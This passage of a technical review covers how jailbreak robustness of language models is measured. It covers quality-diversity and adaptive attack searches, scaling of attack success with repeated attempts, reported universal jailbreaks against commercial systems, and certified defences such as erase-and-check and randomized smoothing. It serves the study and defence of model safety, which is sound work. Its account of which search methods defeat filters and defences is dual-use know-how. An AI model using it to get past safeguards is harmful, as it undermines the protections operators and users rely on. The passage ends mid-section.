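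The search began with 100 prompts and ran for 15,000 rounds per model. Half the changes moved a prompt along one of the two features. The others paraphrased it, swapped names or nouns, added a short string or combined two prompts. Two judge models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the responses from 0 to 1 in ten categories of harm, and the prompt's score was its highest category score. A cell counted as a failure if its stored prompt scored above 0.5.

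| Model | Cells filled | Cells above the cut-off | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 (63.0%) | 370 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 (36.3%) | 146 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 (72.3%) | 0 | 0.50 |

Llama-3-8B failed in 94% of its filled cells. GPT-OSS-20B's failures clustered among direct requests that claimed little or moderate authority, and among requests that claimed the most authority.

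The researchers gave the same budget to random prompts and to three methods that each search for a single worst prompt. PAIR uses a language model to refine a prompt repeatedly, TAP explores a branching tree of rewrites, and GCG optimises a string of tokens. Each entry below gives the share of cells filled, then the number above the cut-off.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
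| MAP-Elites | 63.0% / 370 | 36.3% / 146 | 72.3% / 0 |
| PAIR | 61.4% / 291 | 63.2% / 73 | 58.6% / 0 |
| TAP | 41.8% / 255 | 25.6% / 68 | 30.1% / 0 |
| GCG | 7.2% / 173 | 34.7% / 0 | Not tested |
| Random prompts | 5.3% / 30 | 0.8% / 3 | 9.0% / 0 |

At least one of GCG's figures for Llama-3-8B must be wrong, because 7.2% of the grid is only 45 cells.

On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled 395 cells and MAP-Elites filled 227, but MAP-Elites found twice as many failing cells. Munshi and colleagues emphasise the share of filled cells that failed, which was 64.3% for MAP-Elites and 18.5% for PAIR. That share is a poor measure of a search because leaving harmless cells empty raises it. The comparison also favours MAP-Elites because half of its changes moved prompts along the same two features that define the cells. *AutoPI* (2026), which measures attacks on automated agents, identifies a similar circularity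 when one list of techniques is used both to generate attacks and to count them, so it adds a measure of diversity that does not use the list.

Results can also vary widely between runs. Munshi and colleagues mapped five more models three times each, with 3,000 queries per run. The number of failing cells averaged 146 for Mistral Large 3, with a standard deviation of 77, and 85 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a standard deviation of about 1.

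### What a cell can show

An empty cell normally means that no prompt with those features was tested. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled at least 168 cells that MAP-Elites left empty, so prompts with those features exist and MAP-Elites missed them.

Some empty cells in these maps may represent prompts that were tested and drew very safe responses. The features describe only the prompt, so random prompts should fill about the same number of cells whichever model answers them. But they filled about 33 cells for Llama-3-8B, 5 for GPT-OSS-20B and 56 for GPT-5-Mini. The published settings include an "empty-cell quality threshold" of 0.05, which may explain the difference if the program discarded prompts with very safe responses because they scored below it. The map does not distinguish cells left empty this way from untested ones.

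A filled cell below the cut-off means only that the search found no failure there. If the 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token endings were spread evenly over the grid, each cell would contain about 10⁹¹ of them. For GPT-5-Mini, the 15,000 queries average about 33 per filled cell. Even if all 33 were independent random draws from a cell and none failed, up to 8.7% of prompts drawn the same way could still fail, at 95% confidence.

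The result for GPT-5-Mini also depends on the cut-off, because its highest score was exactly 0.50 and only scores above 0.50 counted as failures. Every method had the same maximum on this model, as did GCG on GPT-OSS-20B. This maximum may come from the scoring formula. The settings give equal weight to the judges' votes and their average confidence, so if the score is the average of the two, a response that neither judge calls unsafe can score at most 0.50. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test of GPT-5-Mini that filled 14 cells, 7 of which exceeded a cut-off of 0.30.

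A failing cell is better evidence, but it is usually based on one response. If every prompt had a harm probability of at most one in a million, 15,000 responses would have at most a 1.5% chance of including a harmful one. Hundreds of failing cells therefore show that some prompts are outside the safe region for that harm limit, unless the judges wrongly labelled responses as harmful. For a limit of 1%, 15,000 responses could include 150 harmful ones even if every prompt were inside the region, so the evaluator would need to test each stored prompt repeatedly.

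The map also leaves out topic and every other feature not on its two axes. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, for example, rewording sometimes overcame refusals to write ransomware text but never refusals to write malware code. Taking the highest of ten category scores also hides which kind of harm occurred. Adding a third feature with 25 intervals would reveal more, but it would raise the number of cells to 15,625, more than the number of queries.

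The coordinates are uncertain because a model assigns them. Each interval is 0.04 wide, so a change of 0.1 in GPT-5-Mini's rating would move a prompt two or three cells. Language models may also tend to give round numbers when they rate text. If GPT-5-Mini used only multiples of 0.05, four rows and four columns would stay empty, because those values fall into only 21 of the 25 intervals. All three maps have horizontal bands at certain levels of authority. Munshi and colleagues suggest that the tested models recognise authority at distinct thresholds, but the bands could also come from GPT-5-Mini's ratings.

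The share of failing cells does not estimate the share of failing prompts. If 99% of a service's users write direct requests without claiming authority, most of their prompts will fall into a few cells. The other cells could all fail with little effect on the service's overall failure rate.

### Are the boundaries smooth?

Munshi and colleagues conclude that failures form extended regions with a continuous structure. Because prompts are discrete, they define continuity on the two features and on sentence embeddings instead of on token sequences. But a score is a function of the two features only if all prompts with the same feature values have the same score. The map avoids this problem by keeping the highest score in each cell.

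Keeping only the highest score in each cell can make scattered failures look like a solid region. Llama-3-8B had about 38 queries per filled cell. If every prompt had a 7% chance of failing, whatever its features, 38 independent tests would find at least one failure in about 94% of cells, which matches the observed share. The real failures may well depend on the features, but the map alone cannot show this. An evaluator could check by testing many new prompts in each cell and comparing the failure rates.

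Even the highest scores can change abruptly. Bhatt and colleagues mapped GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same kind of grid and measured a maximum slope (change in score per unit of distance) of 23.63. Neighbouring cells are about 0.04 apart, so the score changed by about 0.95 from one cell to the next, which is nearly the whole range of the 0-to-1 scale. An evaluator who interpolated between tested cells could therefore be badly wrong about an untested cell between them.

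Although prompts are discrete, any chain of single-token edits from a prompt below the cut-off to one above it must include at least one edit that crosses the cut-off. Finding that edit locates a boundary between two particular prompts but gives no information about prompts outside the chain.

### The theorem about continuous defences

Some defences rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. Munshi and colleagues argue that no continuous defence of this kind can remove the regions of failure without changing safe prompts. The argument comes from Bhatt and colleagues. Let f(x) be the harm score of prompt x, c the cut-off and D(x) the prompt after rewriting. The theorem has these premises:

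- The space of prompts is connected, which roughly means that it is all in one piece, and any two different points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap.
- The score f is continuous, and some prompts score below c and others above it.
- The defence D is continuous, so small changes to a prompt produce small changes to its rewritten form.
- D leaves every prompt with a score below c unchanged.

Therefore, D also leaves unchanged at least one prompt z with f(z) = c, so D cannot bring every score below c.

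As a simple case, suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and c = 0.5. The defence D must leave every number below 0.5 unchanged, and because D is continuous, it must leave 0.5 unchanged too. The general proof has the same form. In a connected space, safe prompts come arbitrarily close to some prompt that is not safe. That prompt's score must be exactly c, and D must leave that prompt unchanged because D is continuous.

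A prompt exactly at the cut-off may do little harm. To prove that some prompts stay above the cut-off, Bhatt and colleagues also assume that f and D change at limited rates and that the score rises away from z faster than the defence can lower it.

Token sequences do not satisfy the theorem's premises, because they are separate points with nothing between them. The researchers give a counterexample with two prompts, a safe one scoring 0 and an unsafe one scoring 1. A defence that replaces the unsafe prompt with the safe one removes the only failure and leaves the safe prompt unchanged. The researchers also state that the theorem does not cover safety training, output filters or defences that block prompts abruptly.

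They try to extend the result to real prompts in two ways. One relies on the fact that a continuous function can pass through any finite set of measured scores. Such a function could also fit scores assigned by coin flips, so this fact is not evidence that a model's behaviour is smooth. The point z might also lie between prompts, in which case no user could enter a prompt that corresponds to it.

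A separate theorem for finite sets shows that a defence which removes every failure and leaves safe prompts unchanged must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. A service can easily accept this constraint. For example, a filter that replaces every unsafe prompt with the same harmless sentence meets all the requirements.

Munshi and colleagues tested three defences on Llama-3-8B. The last column of the table multiplies the first two percentages by the number of cells.

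| Defence | Cells filled | Filled cells above the cut-off | Approximate number above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 93.9% | 370 |
| Filter for improbable-looking text | 52.6% | 94.2% | 310 |
| Paraphrasing | 50.9% | 89.0% | 283 |
| Rewriting according to stated principles | 18.7% | 91.5% | 107 |

The researchers emphasise that the share of filled cells above the cut-off hardly changed. But with the last defence, the number of failing cells fell by about 71%, and only 27.3% of the cells that originally failed still did. Most of that decline came from cells that became empty. The decline in those cells is evidence of protection if the program left them empty because the responses were safe, but not if the search failed to reach them.

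They also report that no result violated their bound,

f(D(x)) ≥ c − L·K·(distance from x to the nearest safe prompt),

where L and K are the maximum rates of change of f and D. This agreement was guaranteed. Their estimates are L = 6.75 and, for the last defence, K = 13.14. One cell away from a safe prompt, the bound is 0.5 − 6.75 × 13.14 × 0.04, or about −3. No score can be below zero, so no result could have violated it. The estimates of K for the other defences are larger, which makes their bounds even weaker.

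### Measuring coverage and diversity

Later studies in 2026 show how much a map depends on its features and setting. *T-MAP* (2026) tested GPT-5-Mini, the model with no failing cells in the earlier map, as an agent that could use tools such as email and a file system. Its grid combined eight kinds of risk with eight styles of attack. After 300 prompts in each of five environments, the agent had fully carried out a harmful action in 57.8% of cells on average. The study used a different judge and search method, so access to tools may not explain the whole difference. Still, the absence of failures on one map is weak evidence that the model is safe in another configuration.

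*T-MAP* also treats filled cells as an incomplete measure of diversity, because an attacker could fill many cells by rewording one attack. It therefore counts the distinct sequences of tool calls that led to harm, which averaged 21.8 per environment. About 37 cells were successful, so some must have shared a sequence. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, make the related point that MAP-Elites solutions can be well spread over the chosen features but still concentrated in a small part of the underlying search space.

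A coarse judge can make the map harder to interpret. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) used attack strategy, text encoding and prompt length as features, and filled 36 of 216 cells. The judge checked for refusal phrases and had an error rate of about 12% in a manual check of 50 responses. Every prompt contained the same vague placeholder request instead of a specific harmful one. The map is therefore better evidence of which styles avoid a refusal than of which ones produce harm.

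Some programs group similar prompts as they find them instead of using a fixed grid. The number of groups depends on how the program measures similarity. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, grouped the same 3,139 prompts in several ways and got from 10 to 463 groups with the same similarity threshold. One method put 96% of the grouped prompts into a single group that mixed many topics. In new searches, a method that ended with a median of 2 groups found prompts about as harmful as one that ended with 55.

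Diversity measures can also rank searches in opposite orders. *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, compared searches that were each given about 1,000 evaluations. A method based on a fixed grid found harmful prompts that were further apart on average in embedding space, but the researchers' own method found a larger number of separate clusters. The researchers advise against reducing diversity to a single number.

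Other studies propose measures for particular purposes:

- *AutoPI* counts the share of known attack techniques that succeed at least once. This share grows with the number of successes, so the study compares attackers at equal sample sizes.
- *ASPIRE* (2026) measures how evenly failures are spread over categories. If p_k is the share of failures in category k, the measures are the entropy, −Σ p_k ln p_k, divided by its maximum, and the Gini–Simpson index, 1 − Σ p_k². With four categories, 100 failures split 97, 1, 1 and 1 cover every category but score only 0.12 and 0.06. An even split scores 1 and 0.75.
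- *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes union coverage, the share of harmful requests for which any tested variant of an attack succeeds. If two variants each succeed on 30% of requests, union coverage can be anywhere from 30% to 60%, depending on how much they overlap.

*Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) describes a trade-off when computing power is limited. A search can increase its coverage by relying on a few effective strategies, which reduces diversity, or by using phrases that real users are unlikely to write. A map built to find as many failures as possible may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary use.

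No share of covered cells, however high, limits how bad the remaining cells can be. Shihab and Afrin (2026) prove this in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, which concerns models that score the steps of a mathematical solution. They illustrate it with an artificial grid of 576 cells with known severities, up to a maximum of 1. After they repaired every cell that the search covered, the worst remaining severity was 0.95 at both 55% and 82% coverage, and 0.62 at 96%.

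They also prove what would be enough for a bound on the worst case. If a is the highest loss at any tested point, r is the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested point, and the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

worst loss ≤ a + L·r.

This bound is hard to use for prompts. If changing one token can raise the harm score from 0 to 1, L is at least 1 per token. Any untested prompt is at least one token from a tested one, so r is also at least 1. The bound is therefore at least 1, the highest possible score, until the evaluator has tested every prompt.

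## Adversarial search as an upper bound on the region

Quality-diversity search samples many kinds of prompt, whereas an adversarial search concentrates on finding one failure near a given request. If it finds one, the safe region around the request extends no further than the distance to that failure.

### Searching for the worst nearby prompt

Let x be a harmful request and D a distance between prompts, such as the number of added tokens. The search is an optimisation problem:

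minimise L(f(x′)) over all prompts x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ d.

Here f is the complete system, including any filters, and d is the largest distance allowed. L is a loss that is low when the system complies. A common choice is L = −log P(t | x′), where t is a fixed opening of a compliant answer. The loss is 13.8 when the model gives that opening a probability of one in a million, and 0.7 when the probability is 50%. The search can therefore measure progress even while the model refuses every time. But a response can open compliantly and then refuse, so a judge still has to read the final response.

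Call a request robust at distance d if every prompt within that distance is inside the safe region. One confirmed failure shows that a request is not robust. The attack success rate is the share of tested requests for which the search found a prompt that drew a harmful response. If the judge is right and the harm probability of each of those prompts exceeds ε, then

share of tested requests that are robust at distance d ≤ 1 − attack success rate.

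Each successful attack lowers this upper bound. It also limits the radius around the request, since a failure five tokens away means that the radius is at most four. The number of prompts in the region hardly changes, because each attack removes only one prompt out of 10⁹⁴.

An unsuccessful search does not change the upper bound. In their longest search, Chen and colleagues tried up to 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or up to 256,000 prompts per request. With GPT-2's vocabulary, that would cover about one in 4 × 10⁸⁸ of the possible 20-token endings, so a search of this size is informative only if the candidates are well chosen.

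### Why gradients are only a rough guide

A model converts each token into a vector, e, before processing it. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, predicts how the loss would respond to a small change in that vector:

L(e′) ≈ L(e) + (e′ − e) · ∇L(e).

The prediction is accurate when e′ is very close to e, but replacing a token moves e to another token's vector, which may be far away. Suppose each token's vector is a single number, the current token is 0, the only alternative is 1, and the loss is (e − 0.3)², which is lowest at 0.3. The current loss is 0.09 and the slope at 0 is −0.6, so the predicted loss at 1 is 0.09 − 0.6 = −0.51. The actual loss at 1 is 0.49, more than five times the current loss.

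Filters make gradients even less useful. If a filter either blocks a prompt or lets it through, its output is constant on each side of the threshold, so the gradient doesn't show which replacement would get through.

Chen and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a filter against improbable-looking text, using a search that chose candidates by their gradients. In three runs on the same 50 requests, the search succeeded on 4%, 42% and 82% of them. Without gradients, it succeeded on 86% to 90%. An evaluator who had done only the least successful run would have reported that up to 96% of the requests might be robust.

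### Testing with and without knowledge of the defence

An evaluation is adaptive if the search takes the defence into account. In a non-adaptive evaluation, the researcher searches for failures of some other system, often the undefended model, and then tries the resulting prompts on the defended model.

Chen and colleagues did both with 50 requests from AdvBench, adding 20 tokens to each. The table gives the share of requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct still refused.

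| Defence | Non-adaptive search | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Filter for improbable-looking text | 100% | 0% |
| Examples of refusals added to the prompt | 100% | 0% |
| Reminder to behave safely | 98% | 0% |
| Added text trained to resist attacks | 100% | 0% |
| Random replacement of tokens | 100% | 82% |
| Random masking of tokens | 100% | 80% |

For the first four defences, the non-adaptive results mainly show that prompts designed for one system fail on another. The 100% result for the filter was also partly luck. The 8.0% success rate given earlier for a search that ignored the filter is the average of three runs, which succeeded on 0%, 2% and 22% of requests.

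The result depends on the search even for an undefended model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate without any defence ranged from 0% to 86% across six attack methods. Each rate is an upper bound on robustness to attacks within that method's limits, and the lowest is the most informative.

The pattern holds for many other defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 published defences it tested, although most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero.

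An adaptive search with full access to the model is a harder test than most real attackers could run. Chen and colleagues note that a defence with 0% robustness in their table may still be useful against people who cannot see the model's weights or the filter's scores. The adaptive figure shows whether a failure exists nearby, while the non-adaptive figure gives some indication of how easily a less informed person would find it.

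The judge in these tests checked only for a fixed list of refusal phrases, so it would count a nonsensical or vague answer that contained none of them as a successful attack. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people confirmed only about a fifth of the attack responses that an automatic judge had called harmful. The zeros in the table therefore show that the refusals disappeared, but the share of requests with a harmful response could be well below 100%.

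### Why random defences look stronger than they are

Three of the defences randomly replace tokens, mask tokens or change characters in each prompt before the model reads it. With these defences, the three tested models still refused 62% to 88% of requests under the adaptive search. Chen and colleagues think the refusal rates were this high mostly because the defences obstructed the search.

The argument concerns a safety detector. Adding an ending that asks the model to refuse can make a harmful request harmless, so some endings of 20 tokens should change the detector's label. If a search still gives a robustness above 60%, it has probably missed these endings. The argument shows that the detector's label can change, but not that the model would then do harm.

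Randomness obstructs a search because it makes the loss noisy. Suppose a random alteration typically shifts the measured loss by about 1, while the best replacement lowers it by only 0.05. Among 512 candidates that each receive one random alteration, the luckiest will appear to have a loss about 3 below average. The search will usually choose a lucky candidate instead of a good one, so the next step will start from a prompt no better than the last.

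The non-adaptive results provide more direct evidence. With random token replacement, Vicuna-7B refused 82% of requests under the adaptive search, but only 16% under a simpler method that adds example exchanges to the prompt and is not adapted to the defence. The simpler method is not subject to the 20-token limit, so its result does not disprove the 82% for short endings, but it shows that 82% is a poor guide to the model's robustness against prompts in general.

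A random defence also makes a new draw on every try, so the same prompt may fail once and succeed later. This means p(x) has to include the randomness of both the defence and the model. An attack alone cannot show how robust these defences are, so Chen and colleagues also prove lower bounds on their robustness.

### How success grows with effort

A larger search budget can break a model that appeared robust. Chen and colleagues' adaptive search, whose success rates of 88.0% and 99.3% were given earlier, failed in 18 of 150 trials with 100 steps but in only 1 with up to 500 steps. Nearly all the robustness that remained after 100 steps was therefore due to the small budget.

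The growth is easier to model for attacks that simply try again. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability θ, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − θ)^N. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of θ = 1%, for which the chance for the same model rises from 1% with one attempt to about 60% with 90 and about 98% with 400.

Requests differ in θ, and the average over them behaves differently from any single one. For one request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with N. Yet *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which −log of the average success rate fell only as a power of the number of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive such a law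 by assuming that θ follows a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(α−1) (1 − θ)^(β−1). Averaging (1 − θ)^N over this distribution gives, for large N,

share of requests with no success ≈ C · N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)

and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The easy requests fail early, and those that remain have ever smaller values of θ, so progress slows.

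The constant C cancels if the evaluator starts from a measured success rate after n attempts, A(n):

A(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − A(n)) · (n/N)^α.

For example, suppose that attacks have succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 attempts each and that α is 0.4. Each tenfold increase in attempts then divides the remaining share of requests by 10^0.4, or about 2.5. The success rate rises to 84% after 1,000 attempts and 94% after 10,000. It rises faster when α is larger. One sentence in the paper reverses this relationship, but the formulas are consistent.

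Feng and colleagues tested the forecast on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. They estimated α from 100 attempts per request and predicted the success rate after 1,000. For comparison, they made a simple forecast that used each request's observed success rate as its θ. The table gives results from one of their two judges.

| Attack method | Model | Measured at 1,000 | Simple forecast | Beta forecast |
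|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained to write endings | GPT-4.1-mini | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Random changes to letters | GPT-4.1-mini | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Random changes to letters | Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewriting by a reasoning model | GPT-4.1-mini | 100.0% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| Rewriting by a reasoning model | Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

Over all 12 combinations of method, model and judge, the average error was 1.66 percentage points for the Beta forecast and 12.04 for the simple one. The simple forecast is too low because it assumes that a request with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed. If the chance of success per attempt, θ, is 0.5%, there is a 61% chance that 100 attempts all fail, but less than a 1% chance that 1,000 do.

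The ranking of attack methods can change with the number of attempts allowed. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to letters succeeded less often than the trained attack model on the first attempt, but more often within 15 attempts. An evaluator who compared the two methods on a single attempt would have chosen the weaker one for a test that allowed 15.

The forecast can overestimate attack success because a continuous Beta distribution gives no weight to θ = 0, so the predicted success rate always approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. If a given attack method could never succeed on 5% of requests, the true curve would level off at 95%, and a fit to the first 100 attempts might not reveal this. The forecast also applies to only one attack method, one model and one judge, and a better attack could raise the measured success rate above it. Because the forecast identifies no failing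 prompts, it is an estimate of the future upper bound and not itself a bound.

### Effort against deployed systems

Outside testers of commercial systems often report how long they took to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests without being redesigned for each one. A single universal jailbreak produces a failing prompt near almost every request in its category, so it can lower the upper bound on the robust share to nearly zero.

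The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Under these jailbreaks, the systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak in one system and more than 7 hours in another released six months later. The first had a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new method.

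The ratio of about 40 is imprecise because it rests on one search per system. If every hour of work has the same chance of success, search times follow an exponential distribution, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of average times runs from just over 1 to about 1,600. The need for a new method is better evidence of improvement than the ratio.

The effort needed to break a single system also varies with the type of request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on AISI's work, reports about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Models with published weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that scores on a standard capability test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

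Six hours of expert work was still enough for AISI to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. A fix creates a new system with a different safe region, so the old result no longer gives an upper bound on that region. Confirming that the known jailbreak has stopped working doesn't show how long it would take to find another.

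OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a much larger search. One part of the automated testing used about 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the tested model's own computation. The search had access to the model's written reasoning and the internal safety policies, which outsiders don't see. It found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and OpenAI added measures against them. Four outside firms, which could see how different layers of the safeguards responded, found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria.

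Those criteria require more than a single harmful response. A jailbreak has to give access to behaviour that the policy forbids, and OpenAI also measures how much the jailbreak weakens the model's ability to do the task. The firms' result therefore does not rule out isolated failures. The system card does not report how many hours the firms spent, so their lack of success is hard to compare with AISI's six hours on GPT-5.5.

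OpenAI also used a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to defeat earlier models. On severe biological requests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% and Astra refused 98.2%. The set disadvantages the older models by design because its prompts target them. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, so Astra's score is less likely to be the result of memorising attacks. But the attackers did not adapt any of the prompts to Astra, so the 98.2% measures refusal only under non-adaptive attack. A separate test let attackers adjust over several turns and counted Astra as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any of n attempts.

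Anthropic reports that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. That finding depends on how the company ranks severity. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes how an outside hacker announced a jailbreak after the release of Fable 5 and the company replied that it was not a real one. Without a shared definition of a jailbreak, the two sides can disagree about whether the same response is a failure.

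### What makes two figures comparable

A statement such as "the model resisted 90% of attacks" can't be compared with another until both specify the following:

- **Access:** whether the search could use the model's weights, its token probabilities, its reasoning or only its responses.
- **Budget:** how many prompts and responses the search used per request, and how much computing or expert time. A "step" may involve one prompt or 512.
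- **Distance:** which changes to the request the search could make, and how many.
- **Judge:** what counted as a success, and how often the judge is wrong.
- **Adaptation:** whether the search took account of the defence that the figure describes.

The judge's false alarms add up as the budget grows, as they do when a single prompt is sampled repeatedly. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* also describes this problem. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of responses as harmful, with independent errors, a model that never responded harmfully would appear to fail on about 60% of requests after 90 attempts. Feng and colleagues' two judges also gave different success rates for the same attack on Llama-3.1-8B, 97.6% and 88.0% after 1,000 attempts with random changes to letters.

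Researchers also differ in how they combine repeated attempts. Most count a request as broken if any attempt succeeds, but *The Great Pretender* (2026) considers a rule that requires every attempt to succeed. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, ten attempts give a success rate of 99.9% under the first rule and 0.1% under the second. The first rule suits a small harm limit, where even one harmful response in many is too many. The second measures how reliably an attacker could use the prompt.

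A model may also score high because it refuses more requests of every kind. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), much of Fable 5's apparent advantage under one adaptive search came from declining to engage. OpenAI warns of a similar effect in some of the scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model. Such a score is still correct, but it should be reported with the model's refusal rate on harmless requests.

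Some defences take too many resources to attack adaptively. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) uses adversaries that know the defence they face, and it identifies the one defence for which the budget did not allow such a test. A reader can then treat that defence's figure as a looser upper bound than the others.

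## Certificates from randomly altering the prompt

For some safety detectors, researchers can prove that there are no failures within a stated distance of a prompt, which an unsuccessful search cannot show. They call such a proof a certificate, and it covers every prompt within that distance, including those that nobody has tested. To make a proof possible, the detector checks many altered versions of each prompt, some of which no longer contain the attacker's changes.

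### Deleting tokens and checking what remains

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, introduced the first method of this kind for language models, called erase-and-check. It defends against attacks that leave a harmful request intact and add tokens to it. The simplest version covers added endings of up to d tokens:

1. Run a safety filter on the whole prompt.
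2. Delete the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flagged any version.

Let P be a harmful request that the filter flags on its own, and suppose an attacker adds an ending of m tokens, where m is at most d. Deleting the last m tokens gives back P, which the filter flags, so the procedure labels the attacked prompt harmful whichever tokens the attacker chose. With GPT-2's vocabulary, 21 runs of the filter therefore cover all 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token endings.

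If the filter is random and flags P with probability q, the procedure flags the attacked prompt with probability at least q. The filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests is therefore a lower bound on the procedure's detection rate under attack, and an evaluator can measure this bound without running any attack. Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. Llama 2, instructed to classify prompts, flagged 92% of 520 AdvBench requests. DistilBERT, a small classifier that they trained for the task, flagged all 120 requests held back for testing, though at 95% confidence it could miss up to 2.5% of similar requests. Without the procedure, a search needed only 12 added tokens to reduce DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

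The computation required rises steeply if the attacker can add tokens in other places. Suppose a prompt has 36 tokens, and up to 20 of them may come from an attacker.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Shortened versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 20 |
| In one block anywhere | 530 |
| At separate positions anywhere | About 55 billion |

For a single block, the procedure tries all 36 one-token deletions, all 35 deletions of two neighbouring tokens, and so on up to 20 tokens. For scattered tokens, it has to try every set of up to 20 positions. With DistilBERT on one graphics processor, covering a block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt, while covering six scattered tokens took 28 seconds. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions is faster and still caught more than 90% of prompts with an attack added at the end, but it gives no guarantee.

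Every extra version is another chance for a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of versions, with independent errors, the procedure would flag about 2% of harmless prompts with 21 versions and 41% with 531. In tests with endings of up to 20 tokens, it labelled 97% of harmless prompts correctly with Llama 2 as the filter and 98% with DistilBERT. But ChatGPT wrote those prompts in response to a request for "safe and useful prompts", and they cover topics such as solar energy and Marie Curie. The false-alarm rate could be much higher for requests closer to the limits of a policy.

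The method inevitably produces some false alarms. If a user quotes a harmful request and then asks why it is dangerous, deleting the question leaves the harmful request, so the method flags the prompt. The guarantee also no longer holds if the attacker changes a single word of the request itself, because no deletion can then restore the original request.

### Averaging a detector over random alterations

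Randomized smoothing, a technique first developed for images, can cover substitutions. Chen and colleagues apply it to safety detectors. Let f(z) be the detector's harm score for a text z, between 0 and 1. The smoothed detector alters the prompt x at random, scores the result, and averages over all possible alterations:

g(x) = Σ p(z|x) f(z),

where the sum runs over all texts z, and p(z|x) is the probability that the random alteration turns x into z. The smoothed detector labels x harmful if g(x) is at least the threshold τ. The alteration may be masking, which replaces each token with a blank marker with probability β, or random replacement, which swaps each token for a different random token with probability β.

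Altered text can be hard to read, so another model tries to restore it before the detector scores it. The restoring model counts as part of f. If it restores the text poorly, it may lower the average and so weaken the certificate, but the proof remains valid.

Let p_A be the average on the original harmful prompt, and let p_adv be the average after an attacker substitutes d tokens. The aim is a lower bound on p_adv that holds for any d substitutions. A large model is too complicated to analyse directly, so the proof uses only the value of p_A. The bound is the lowest average on the attacked prompt that any possible detector could have if its average on the original prompt is p_A.

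This is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items to pack based on their weights and values. Each text z is an item whose weight is its probability under the original prompt and whose value is its probability under the attacked prompt. The text's harm score, from 0 to 1, is the fraction of the item that is packed. The packed items must weigh exactly p_A in total and have the lowest possible total value.

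The solution is to pack items in increasing order of value-to-weight ratio. Any other packing would include some of a high-ratio item while leaving out some of a low-ratio one, and swapping equal weights of the two would reduce the total value. The real detector corresponds to one possible packing, so its average on the attacked prompt can't be below this minimum.

There are too many texts to sort individually, but texts with the same ratio can be packed as one group, and masking produces only two groups.

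### A worked radius for masking

Suppose the original and attacked prompts differ at d positions. Masking hides all of these positions with probability β^d. The prompts match everywhere else, so each resulting text is equally likely under both and has a ratio of 1. Otherwise, with probability 1 − β^d, at least one of the d original tokens stays visible. The attacked prompt has a different token at that position, so it can never produce such a text, and the ratio is 0.

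The worst possible detector therefore gives its high scores to the texts with ratio 0 first. This uses up to 1 − β^d of the weight and adds nothing to the average on the attacked prompt. Only the remaining weight counts, so

p_adv ≥ p_A − (1 − β^d).

If the right-hand side is negative, the bound is vacuous because the average is never below zero. The table shows a worked example with β = 0.1 and p_A = 0.995.

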